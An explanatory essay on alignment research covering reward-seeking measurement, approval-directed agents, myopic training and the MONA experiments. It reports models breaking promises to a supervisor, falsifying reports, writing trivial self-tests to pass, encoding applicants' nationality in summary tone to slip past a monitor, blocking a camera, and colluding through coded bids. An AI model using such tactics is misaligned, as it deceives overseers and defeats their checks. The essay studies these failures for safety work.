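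A model that sees a grader mentioned in its prompt may suspect a test, so the team used training to change what the models believed instead. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer loops. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on the preferences. For example, if the first copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour.

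The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), explains why the documents had to give two parties opposing preferences. In early trials, the team gave models only one party's preference. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree, and wrote comprehensions for that reason. The team also checked the final method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

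The team then studied four versions of o3 from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version to cover every combination of three coding-style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their preferences among those three parties changed much less. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test about promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

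The promise test also produced the most striking result. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
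|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. But the lying almost stopped when the model learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

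The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic about a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

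The experiments provide little evidence about time horizons because the team never varied when the reward would arrive. Their definition of reward-seeking covers models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it to gain influence later. Any of Mallen's three types could have broken the promise, and so could a schemer whose goals concern 2050.

The results do show that a model can act on a belief about its grader picked up from training documents, with no reminder in the prompt. A model that had read enough about future rewards for today's behaviour might also act on the belief that such rewards will come. Researchers could use the same method to test this, training one copy of a model on documents in which the company regrades financial advice after ten years and another on documents in which the first grade is final. They could then see whether the two copies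 give Priya different advice.

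## Approval-directed agents: judging long-term advice when it is given

In December 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an alternative to machines that pursue goals. An agent he named Arthur considers each action it could take, estimates how highly a man named Hugh would rate that action if he thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent *approval-directed* and calls Hugh its *overseer*. Arthur uses the rating Hugh would give after careful thought, even if Hugh never gives one, whereas the assistant that recommended an elaborate plan to Priya was aiming for the rating it would actually get.

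Suppose a coastal city, whose chief engineer is Hugh, asks Arthur how to prepare for sea-level rise up to 2100. Arthur thinks that if Hugh studied the question for a long time, there is a 40% chance he would expect the sea to rise fast and a 60% chance he would expect it to rise slowly.

| Advice | Hugh's rating if he expects a fast rise | Hugh's rating if he expects a slow rise | Expected rating |
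|---|---|---|---|
| **Build a high wall now** | 9 | 4 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6 |
| **Build a low wall on foundations that could carry a high one** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait until 2040** | 1 | 7 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.6 |

Arthur recommends the low wall. The advice concerns the next 74 years, but Hugh's judgement today determines its score, so a flood in 2070 can't change that score.

Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose a cheap foundation has a 1% chance of giving way and flooding a district, and Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best design 1 and every other design 0, the cheap foundation has an expected rating of 0.99 and a sturdier one 0.01, so Arthur chooses the cheap one. If Hugh instead rates the sturdier design 0.995 whether or not the cheap one would fail, because it costs only slightly more, Arthur chooses the sturdier one. Christiano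 says the ratings between 0 and 1 are meant to handle this kind of uncertainty.

### Which proposals Hugh sees

Hugh has no time to study everything Arthur does. In a later essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano describes a procedure that he says someone could program today, although it would not work well with existing learning methods.

Arthur proposes the low wall. In 99 cases out of 100, the system goes ahead with it. In the remaining case, a second learning program decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, Hugh examines the proposal with as many AI assistants as he needs, each of which works by a similar procedure. He gives Arthur +1 if the proposal seems good and −1 if it doesn't, and scores the challenger the same way on whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then drops the proposal and asks Arthur for a new one.

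Arthur is therefore scored only on proposals that never reach the city. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle separates scored answers from used ones in the same way. Arthur gains nothing from what the wall does to the coast, or from making its own advice come true, but it can still gain by influencing Hugh while he reads.

Christiano's original essay also describes a version in which Hugh can enter a rating for an old action at any later time. A clever Arthur would learn to predict these late ratings. Christiano argues that Arthur still wouldn't try to manipulate them, because it only picks the action with the highest predicted rating, but he wouldn't want to use this version when the stakes are high.

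### Why mistakes might do less harm

Suppose the city had instead built an agent with the goal of minimising flood damage up to 2100. Emptying the city would serve that goal very well. The agent would also have a reason to stop officials from correcting the goal, since a corrected agent would allow more damage.

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to fail more gently. If Hugh is bored and rates proposals after a glance, Arthur gives mediocre advice but has no goal that would lead it to hide the problem. Christiano thinks people would quickly notice and fix such a mistake. This is less reassuring for a sea wall, because mediocre advice might go unnoticed until a bad storm in the 2060s.

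Christiano also argues that an agent needs only a rough understanding of people to know that they don't approve of being killed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, objected that a program learning to predict Hugh might conclude that he approves of whatever maximises some quantity, get that quantity slightly wrong, and do something terrible as a result. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of Hugh. He added that the question is how much it seems comical only because we are humans predicting other humans.

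The second benefit is that nobody has to fix a goal in advance. By 2050 the residents may prefer to move inland, and Arthur would help them if Hugh approved. If Hugh wants to switch Arthur off, he would rate shutting down as Arthur's best action. Arthur could even help redesign itself or choose a new overseer, as long as Hugh approved. One reader pointed out that the new overseer might be a manipulator who had talked Hugh into handing over control.

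Christiano's essay *Abstract approval-direction* adds that judging an action takes much less knowledge than judging a whole future. Imagine an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An overseer can reward the right choice without knowing where the diamond is, as long as they can work out which box is more likely to hold it, given what the AI knows. Similarly, Hugh can judge Arthur's advice without knowing whether the Antarctic ice will collapse this century. But if Arthur's evidence supports a probability of 30%, Hugh has to be able to reach 30% from the same evidence.

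That is still a demanding requirement. Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good its decisions can be. Arthur is like a chess program that plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones. If Arthur finds that restoring a marsh ten miles away would protect the harbour better than any wall, but Hugh can't follow the reasoning even after long study, the city will still get a wall. Christiano thinks Hugh can be somewhat slower than Arthur without much harm, for instance taking a few days to evaluate a decision that Arthur makes in seconds.

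Giving Hugh unlimited time might not help either. Christiano worries that very long reflection could change what Hugh cares about, or convince him that he is living in a simulation. Christiano would rather have Arthur predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, though a few hours is not long to consider a city's next 74 years.

### Approving of how Arthur thinks

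Arthur might exploit errors in Hugh's ratings. If it simply maximised Hugh's rating and could try out thousands of wordings for its report, it would choose the one that most inflated his opinion of the low wall. With a wide enough search, it might find a wording that distorts Hugh's judgement as soon as he reads it. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that some researchers consider this danger a deal-breaker.

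Christiano's remedy is *internal* approval-direction, in which Arthur also chooses each step of its own reasoning because Hugh would rate that step highly. Hugh would approve of Arthur checking tide records but not of it searching for wordings that mislead him, so Arthur never runs that search or finds such a wording. This agent may be better for Hugh than one that gets the highest possible ratings from him.

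A reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level, since he can misjudge a step in the reasoning as easily as a finished report. There is also a regress, because a computer has to move numbers around to work out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another. Christiano answers that the lowest levels follow rules of thumb, which the designers chose because they lead to approved behaviour.

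The practical difficulty seems more serious. The usual way to train a neural network adjusts its internal workings to raise the score of its final output, so it encourages any internal process that helps, including ones Hugh would hate. *Concrete approval-directed agents* leaves open whether anyone can change training so that a person's feedback shapes these processes directly.

### An ordinary reward for every approval

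Richard Ngo's case against myopic training includes a piece of algebra. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be Hugh's approval of action *a* in situation *s*, let *s*′ be the situation that follows, and let γ be the discount rate. Ngo defines an ordinary reward

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′)

where "max" means the approval of the best-rated action *a*′ available at the next step. Suppose that after starting the low wall, the best next step is to set up a fund for raising it, which Hugh rates at 8. After starting the high wall, the best next step is to borrow money to finish it, which he rates at 5. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are as follows.

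| First step | Approval now | Best approval at the next step | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low wall** | 10 | 8 | 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 |
| **High wall** | 6 | 5 | 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 |

A far-sighted agent trained on these rewards also counts later rewards. If it acts well from then on, the low wall is worth 2.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 10 and the high wall 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. These totals equal Hugh's original approvals, so the far-sighted agent makes the same choice as a short-sighted agent trained on approval.

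Without the subtraction, a far-sighted agent trained on the discounted sum of Hugh's approvals would learn to charm him. The low wall and the fund would give it 10 + 7.2 = 17.2. If it instead began with a charming presentation that Hugh rated at 9, and that left him ready to give the next proposal a 10 (discounted to 9), it would get 9 + 9 = 18. Ngo's reward for the presentation is 9 − 9 = 0, so its long-run value is 9, less than the low wall's 10.

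The equivalence means a discount rate of zero doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour. If Hugh approves of whatever he thinks will best protect the city, Arthur has to plan decades ahead to please him, just as it would if its reward depended on the state of the city. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, accepts this part of Ngo's argument and agrees that myopic training probably doesn't lead to myopic cognition.

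The argument doesn't prove that the two kinds of training are equally safe in practice. Nobody would write down the equivalent reward without already having Hugh's approvals, and it gives the agent the extra work of tracing later rewards back to earlier actions. Another researcher objected that the argument proves too much, because every way of behaving maximises some reward, including choosing at random, and an agent that chooses at random isn't trying to gain power.

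The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its training. Suppose that at the fifth step Arthur could break into the computer that stores its scores and give itself 1,000 points. With γ = 0.9, a far-sighted agent values this at 0.9⁴ × 1,000 = 656 points at the first step, so it would give up many points along the way to get there. A short-sighted agent gives it no weight until the fifth step, although it may take the points if it happens to get there. Ngo accepts this difference but doubts that it matters much. He thinks that, with basic precautions, an agent would be very unlikely to stumble on such a trick during training, and that any agent that managed to break in would already have been trying to do so.

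### Whether Hugh can judge a long plan without being manipulated

Ngo also thinks approval makes training much harder. DeepMind's program AlphaGo could learn from whether it won or lost. Training it by approval would have required someone to understand the merits of each move, which Ngo believes would have delayed the program by years or decades. But he grants that for plans lasting decades, results would take far too long to arrive, so the feedback has to include predictions anyway. Shah defends approval with the same point, that nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. The difficulty Ngo describes is therefore mostly unavoidable for the sea wall.

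His argument about manipulation still applies. An AI might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with a supervisor rating each paragraph. Suppose it plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict where the story is going, which means working out the later paragraphs, including the propaganda. The propaganda sways the supervisor into rating the first paragraph slightly higher, and training then reinforces planning to manipulate.

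The supervisor might avoid being swayed by predicting only roughly what comes next. Ngo replies that rough predictions wouldn't be enough to train a capable agent. Someone who approves the parts for a rocket months before assembly has to foresee which nuts and bolts it will need. He thinks engineering generally depends on such details more than persuasion does, so a supervisor who can foresee enough to judge the rocket can probably foresee enough to be swayed.

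Shah's main argument is that small errors in a reward can favour catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval rarely do. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A person judging each move would not have approved of the circling. In experiments described in the next section, Farquhar and colleagues found that even quite inaccurate approval could produce good behaviour, which gives Shah's argument some support.

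Ngo asked what happens if the supervisor approves of actions that lead to collecting more berries. The agent would learn to gather power, because power helps it collect berries. Shah answered that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo said that a supervisor who noticed this could just as well give a low reward, and Shah replied that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards.

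They also disagreed about how errors combine. Suppose a dangerous plan has three steps, and Hugh has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each step. If his errors are independent, the chance that he approves all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. For this kind of reason, one participant thought a dangerous policy was unlikely. Ngo replied that the judgements aren't independent, because the supervisor rates every step by what he expects it to lead to. If all three approvals rest on the same false belief about the plan, the chance that Hugh approves all three is 5%.

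By the end, Shah thought their main disagreement was over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. He thinks they often do. Most people don't work out the results before they reject killing one person to give their organs to five others. The sea wall seems to involve both kinds of judgement. Hugh can't choose between a high wall and a low one without predicting floods, and Ngo's worry is hard to dismiss there. But Hugh can reject a plan that begins with bribing the council without a forecast for 2100.

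### Rating the advice after watching for a while

Hugh could wait for some results before giving ratings. Suppose Arthur surveys the seabed, builds a short trial section of wall and publishes the measurements, all within five years. Hugh then rates each step separately. Ngo calls this *semi-myopia*. Each step still gets only its own rating, so the discount rate is still zero, but the ratings now reflect what happened.

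Hugh would know whether the trial section survived the winter storms, which is much better than guessing. But Arthur now has five years to affect what Hugh sees. For example, it could build the trial section where the waves are weakest, and all three steps would get better ratings. Shah advises anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps to give the ratings before the agent has taken that many. Ngo pointed out that this gives up the benefit of watching, and he doubts that stopping early is enough, since the supervisor still has to predict the remaining steps.

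Waiting also doesn't remove the original problem, because after five years, 69 of the 74 years are still to come and Hugh still has to judge those by prediction.

### Copying Hugh instead of pleasing him

Evan Hubinger thinks that Ngo's argument about manipulation doesn't apply to imitation. Suppose Hugh writes down his own advice before he sees Arthur's, and a program scores Arthur by how closely the two match. Hugh never judges what Arthur's advice would lead to, and Arthur can't raise his score by writing a persuasive report. Similarly, the panel model couldn't sway experts who had sealed their number first.

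Ngo called this a reasonable point but doubted that imitation could compete with other ways of training. An agent that copies Hugh has no reason to suggest the distant marsh if Hugh wouldn't have thought of it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, accepts that approval may do better here, because people are often better at recognising good ideas than at having them. But he warns that an agent trained on approval may also suggest ideas that sound convincing but are worthless. If the flaws take a very long time to show, as with sea walls, the method will look better than it is.

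### Giving Hugh better help

Both approval and imitation would work better with a wiser Hugh. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plans, calls for feedback as good as the overseer would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to think about it.

One method is *iterated amplification*, which Christiano also proposed. Hugh splits the question about the wall into smaller ones, such as how fast the sea will rise, how long concrete lasts in salt water and what the residents can afford. He gives these to several copies of a weak assistant and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to do by itself what Hugh and the copies did together. Hugh works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. This is meant to keep the overseer ahead of the assistant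 being trained, because the overseer is Hugh plus many copies of the previous assistant.

The new assistant can learn either by imitating the group or by getting its approval. According to Hubinger, perfect training by imitation leads towards the equivalent of an enormous tree of people consulting one another. With approval, the tree also contains models, each trained to get the approval of a person who consults an earlier model. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe.

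*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, nobody had evaluated iterated amplification on realistic tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still called it an open question which tasks people can usefully split up.

Some evidence on this splitting comes from *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), in which AI judges had to say what a body of evidence showed. They often picked a side when the evidence conflicted. Making them break down the evidence first corrected between 42% and 55% of these errors, depending on the judge, but the judges had mostly just become readier to report a conflict. By one count, the extra step removed 17 unjustified verdicts that picked a side and added 11 unjustified reports of conflict. An engineer who split up the evidence on sea-level rise in this way might become more cautious without being better informed.

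Combining the answers is also difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that do safety research. Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and someone who treats their answers as independent will be far too confident. If Hugh's assistants all underestimate how fast the ice is melting, he learns very little from their agreement. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

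The other main method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. One could argue for the low wall and the other for the high one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the method assumes the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. Shah describes the judge and one debater as jointly overseeing the other debater. The challenger in Christiano's procedure has a similar role.

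Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

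Debate therefore helped, but readers of a debate still did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that used weighted voting did best, at 65.3%. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped an AI judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

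These experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, but the debaters weren't learning from the judge's verdicts. Arthur would learn from them, and might learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only presented its solutions, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The team then trained the same model to also play a critic that gained whatever the solver lost. This largely prevented the decline, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%.

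In early trials the critic also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they note that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw. They could see all of this because they had the answers to the mathematics problems, but Hugh won't have an answer key for the wall.

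## The MONA experiments: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Rohin Shah, presented Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) at ICML in 2025. They tested approval on three small tasks where they could check the results. They trained agents on a flawed reward and used a better measure, kept out of training, to see what the agents had learned.

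MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that leads to a result the designers did not want. The hack must require at least two of those actions. For example, a pupil who writes his own exam could get a high mark by setting easy questions and then answering them.

### One term out, one term in

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

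*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and *V*(*s*′) is the discounted total of the rewards the agent can expect after it. With MONA, the agent instead learns to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

MONA removes *V* and adds *A*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task. Both terms concern the future. But training estimates *V* from the rewards that followed similar actions, so *V* includes the reward from any trick the agent has found, even one nobody understands. *A* includes only the benefits the overseer expects.

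The overseer fixes each step's score before seeing what the step leads to, and the agent's later actions can't change that score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single replies already do something similar, although MONA can also use a measured reward for the step.

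The scores in these experiments cover very short horizons. The language-model tasks have two steps and the gridworld has at most 50 moves, so the results provide only indirect evidence about advice for 2050.

### Writing the tests and then the code

In the first task, the agent reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. A second model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover a good range of cases. The reward for the code is the share of the agent's own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length. The rating of the tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

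Suppose the agent can write either ten thorough tests, six of which its code will pass, or ten trivial tests, all of which its code will pass. The tests are correct in both cases.

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | What reinforces the tests in ordinary training | What reinforces the tests in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thorough tests** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Trivial tests** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

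The team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When a problem asked for a function that sorts a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its function returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it switched to an even simpler function that always returned the same value. On the sorting problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

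The team ran each method ten times. The ordinary agents earned more reward in training but did worse on a separate set of proper tests. The MONA agents sometimes tried easy tests too, but training didn't reinforce this. MONA didn't reward thorough tests either, so its agents probably wrote better tests than the ordinary agents only because training didn't make their tests worse.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and Farquhar and colleagues report that it sometimes did. The penalty for long code outweighed the reward gained this way.

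### Hiding an applicant's nationality

The second task uses invented applications for a $5,000 loan. The agent summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. A monitor, also a copy of Gemini, penalises any hint of nationality in the summary. The agent earns +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

In this invented world, the correct decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Checking whether income exceeds expenses gives the correct decision 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

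The ordinary agents scored close to 1, and the monitor hardly ever objected. The agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent wrote that she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, and "very little disposable income" when the team changed only her nationality, to English.

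The team also changed the nationality on other applications without changing which decision counted as correct. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed at about 0.4.

One run suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agents to hide what they were doing. In that run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid nationality in the tone. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, probably because of earlier safety training. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a variant of the task in which the model gives its reasoning and recommendation together. Models trained on that variant also hid their use of nationality, although nobody was monitoring them.

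Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the hack needed both steps. They gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and let it make the decisions. Early in training the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the slanted summaries alone were enough to sway a reader. Later the agent did much better, because it had learned to write summaries that it could interpret better than the copy could. Only this later strategy is clearly a multi-step hack.

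### Two boxes and a camera

The third task is a game on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets +1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can earn more by pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view and then pushing both boxes into the hole. If the honest solution takes 6 moves and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 for the honest solution and 1.80 for the hack.

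The team worked out how an ideal agent would play if a second box subtracted a point instead of adding one. They used that agent's expected future score as the overseer's approval and added random noise to imitate less reliable overseers.

They also varied the training horizon. An agent with a horizon of *M* steps learns from the rewards for those steps plus the overseer's approval of what comes after them. With a horizon of one step, this is MONA, and with a horizon as long as the game, it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

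With accurate approval, the one-step agent played as intended, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, the team could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking, but the game was simple enough that they could try every horizon.

Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. The short horizon therefore seems to make the agent safe, and the approval makes it useful.

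The safe horizon depends on how long the hack takes. In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it started hacking. Designers of a real system wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess cautiously. Even a short horizon doesn't rule out hacking, because an agent may set up a hack by accident if the first steps happen to earn high reward on their own.

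The team also tested whether MONA worked only because its agents never discovered the hack. They started training from a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach that behaviour from scratch. All three runs gave similar results.

### An auction without a hack

The team built a fourth task but learned little about MONA from it. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent received a limit price before each auction, and the winner earned its limit minus what it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions.

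The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, with the agent with the lower limit letting the other win for a penny. They expected MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to bid up to their limits.

The MONA agents did so, but the ordinary agents ended up doing the same after trying several ways of colluding. Some shared their limits openly or hinted that they wouldn't push hard in that round. Others used their first bid as a code, opening at 0.0001 if their limit was above average and at 0.01 if it was below. Their rewards jumped when they colluded, but they never settled on it. Farquhar and colleagues mostly blame the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Ordinary training therefore produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

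### Why the overseer can't look up the answer

The overseer may think about the future for as long as necessary, and may ask the agent to explain its plan. But the approval must depend on how good the action seems, never on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
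|---|---|
| **Imagines finishing the task personally** and asks whether the action would help | Rules out good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| **Predicts how useful the action will be** if the agent carries on | Rules out good plans that the overseer can't follow |
| **Asks a stronger predictor**, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
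| **Finishes the task personally in a simulator** and looks at the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| **Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator** | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| **Lets the agent finish the task in reality** | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method. At first the team also listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, although the paper warns about them. A reader of their launch post objected that traders might correctly bet on a good result without anyone understanding how the agent would get it. The team agreed that one could then no longer say people understood the strategy. About three months after publishing the paper, they restated the rule more strictly, saying that the human can't use a market or any other highly accurate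 simulator to predict the outcome and then rate that outcome.

In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality. They would expect a correct decision and bid the price up. An overseer who knew only the price would then approve of the summary and reinforce the hack.

Accurate prediction causes a problem here, as it does with Carlsmith's perfect supervisor. If a simulator perfectly predicts the agent's later rewards, *A* equals *V*, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy when the approval equals the future reward of an agent that plays perfectly. They present this as evidence that MONA can in principle be as capable as ordinary training. But in the camera game, blocking the camera earns the most measured reward, so approval that met this condition would lead MONA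 to block the camera.

The MONA experiments also included a test that deliberately broke the rule. In the loan task, an untrained copy of the model made a decision based on each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent's training was still short-sighted, because its own later decision didn't affect the score for its summary. But the agent still learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would reject English applicants.

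This rule is awkward for long-range advice. Suppose Hugh had an excellent simulator of his coast and rated Arthur's plans by the flood damage it predicted up to 2100. Arthur would then have a reason to look for any plan that scored well, including one that kept damage from being recorded. Hugh would be safer rating the plans on his own understanding of floods, though he would miss good ideas he couldn't follow. The better a market or a chain of forecasts predicts the measured result, the less suitable it is as an overseer under this rule.

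Shah allows one exception. For an agent that uses a computer, he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. An overseer who wrongly approved a click on a restaurant's menu could then approve going back and clicking "Book". He thinks showing the overseer these results would be mostly safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

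### Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one

After publishing, most of the MONA team moved on to other work. The team said they hoped others would test the method on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) instead returned to the camera game and asked what happens when the overseer is a trained model.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast from the team's released results, without repeating the full neural-network training. He then built five kinds of approval. Three were based on exact, noisy and deliberately wrong versions of the ideal agent's expected score. The other two used a pair of simple classifiers trained on example games. One classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended play, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first chance minus the second.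 A move with chances of 70% and 20% would get 0.5. In the fifth kind, Heath also adjusted the classifiers' probabilities to match how often they were right.

| | Hacks the camera | Plays as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** (released results) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| **MONA with exact approval** (released results) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| **MONA with the best learned approval** (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

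With the best learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it also failed the task about seven times out of eight. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance of blocking a camera first, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath says the overseer may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

The test was also very small. The run in the table lasted 1,536 training steps and the longest runs lasted 3,072, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath ran most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to play properly or might start hacking.

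Heath wanted to find out how MONA's safety changes as approval depends more on real outcomes, but he tested only part of that range. His classifiers predict outcomes from past games. He did not test approval based on running a plan in a simulator, with either the overseer or the agent finishing it, and left that to later work. The loan experiment with the untrained copy therefore remains the clearest evidence that such approval causes hacking to return.

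### What MONA costs

MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, because only ordinary training maximises total reward. In the coding task this was an advantage, since the extra reward came from cheating. But if the reward is accurate, the lower reward means worse performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

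A reader asked whether it would be simpler to let the overseer choose the actions. Shah replied that performance on the hidden measures rose during MONA training, so the agents surpassed the models they started from. In the loan task, the overseer was one of those models. The coding result is less convincing because the overseer wasn't told to program badly and so was stronger than the agent at the start. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals an expert's expected future reward, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert on the original reward.

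Designers also have to make each of the agent's steps small enough that the overseer can judge it and it can't cause serious harm by itself. MONA would offer no protection if the agent submitted a complete plan for a sea wall as a single step. The team isn't sure how small the steps would need to be for a very capable system.

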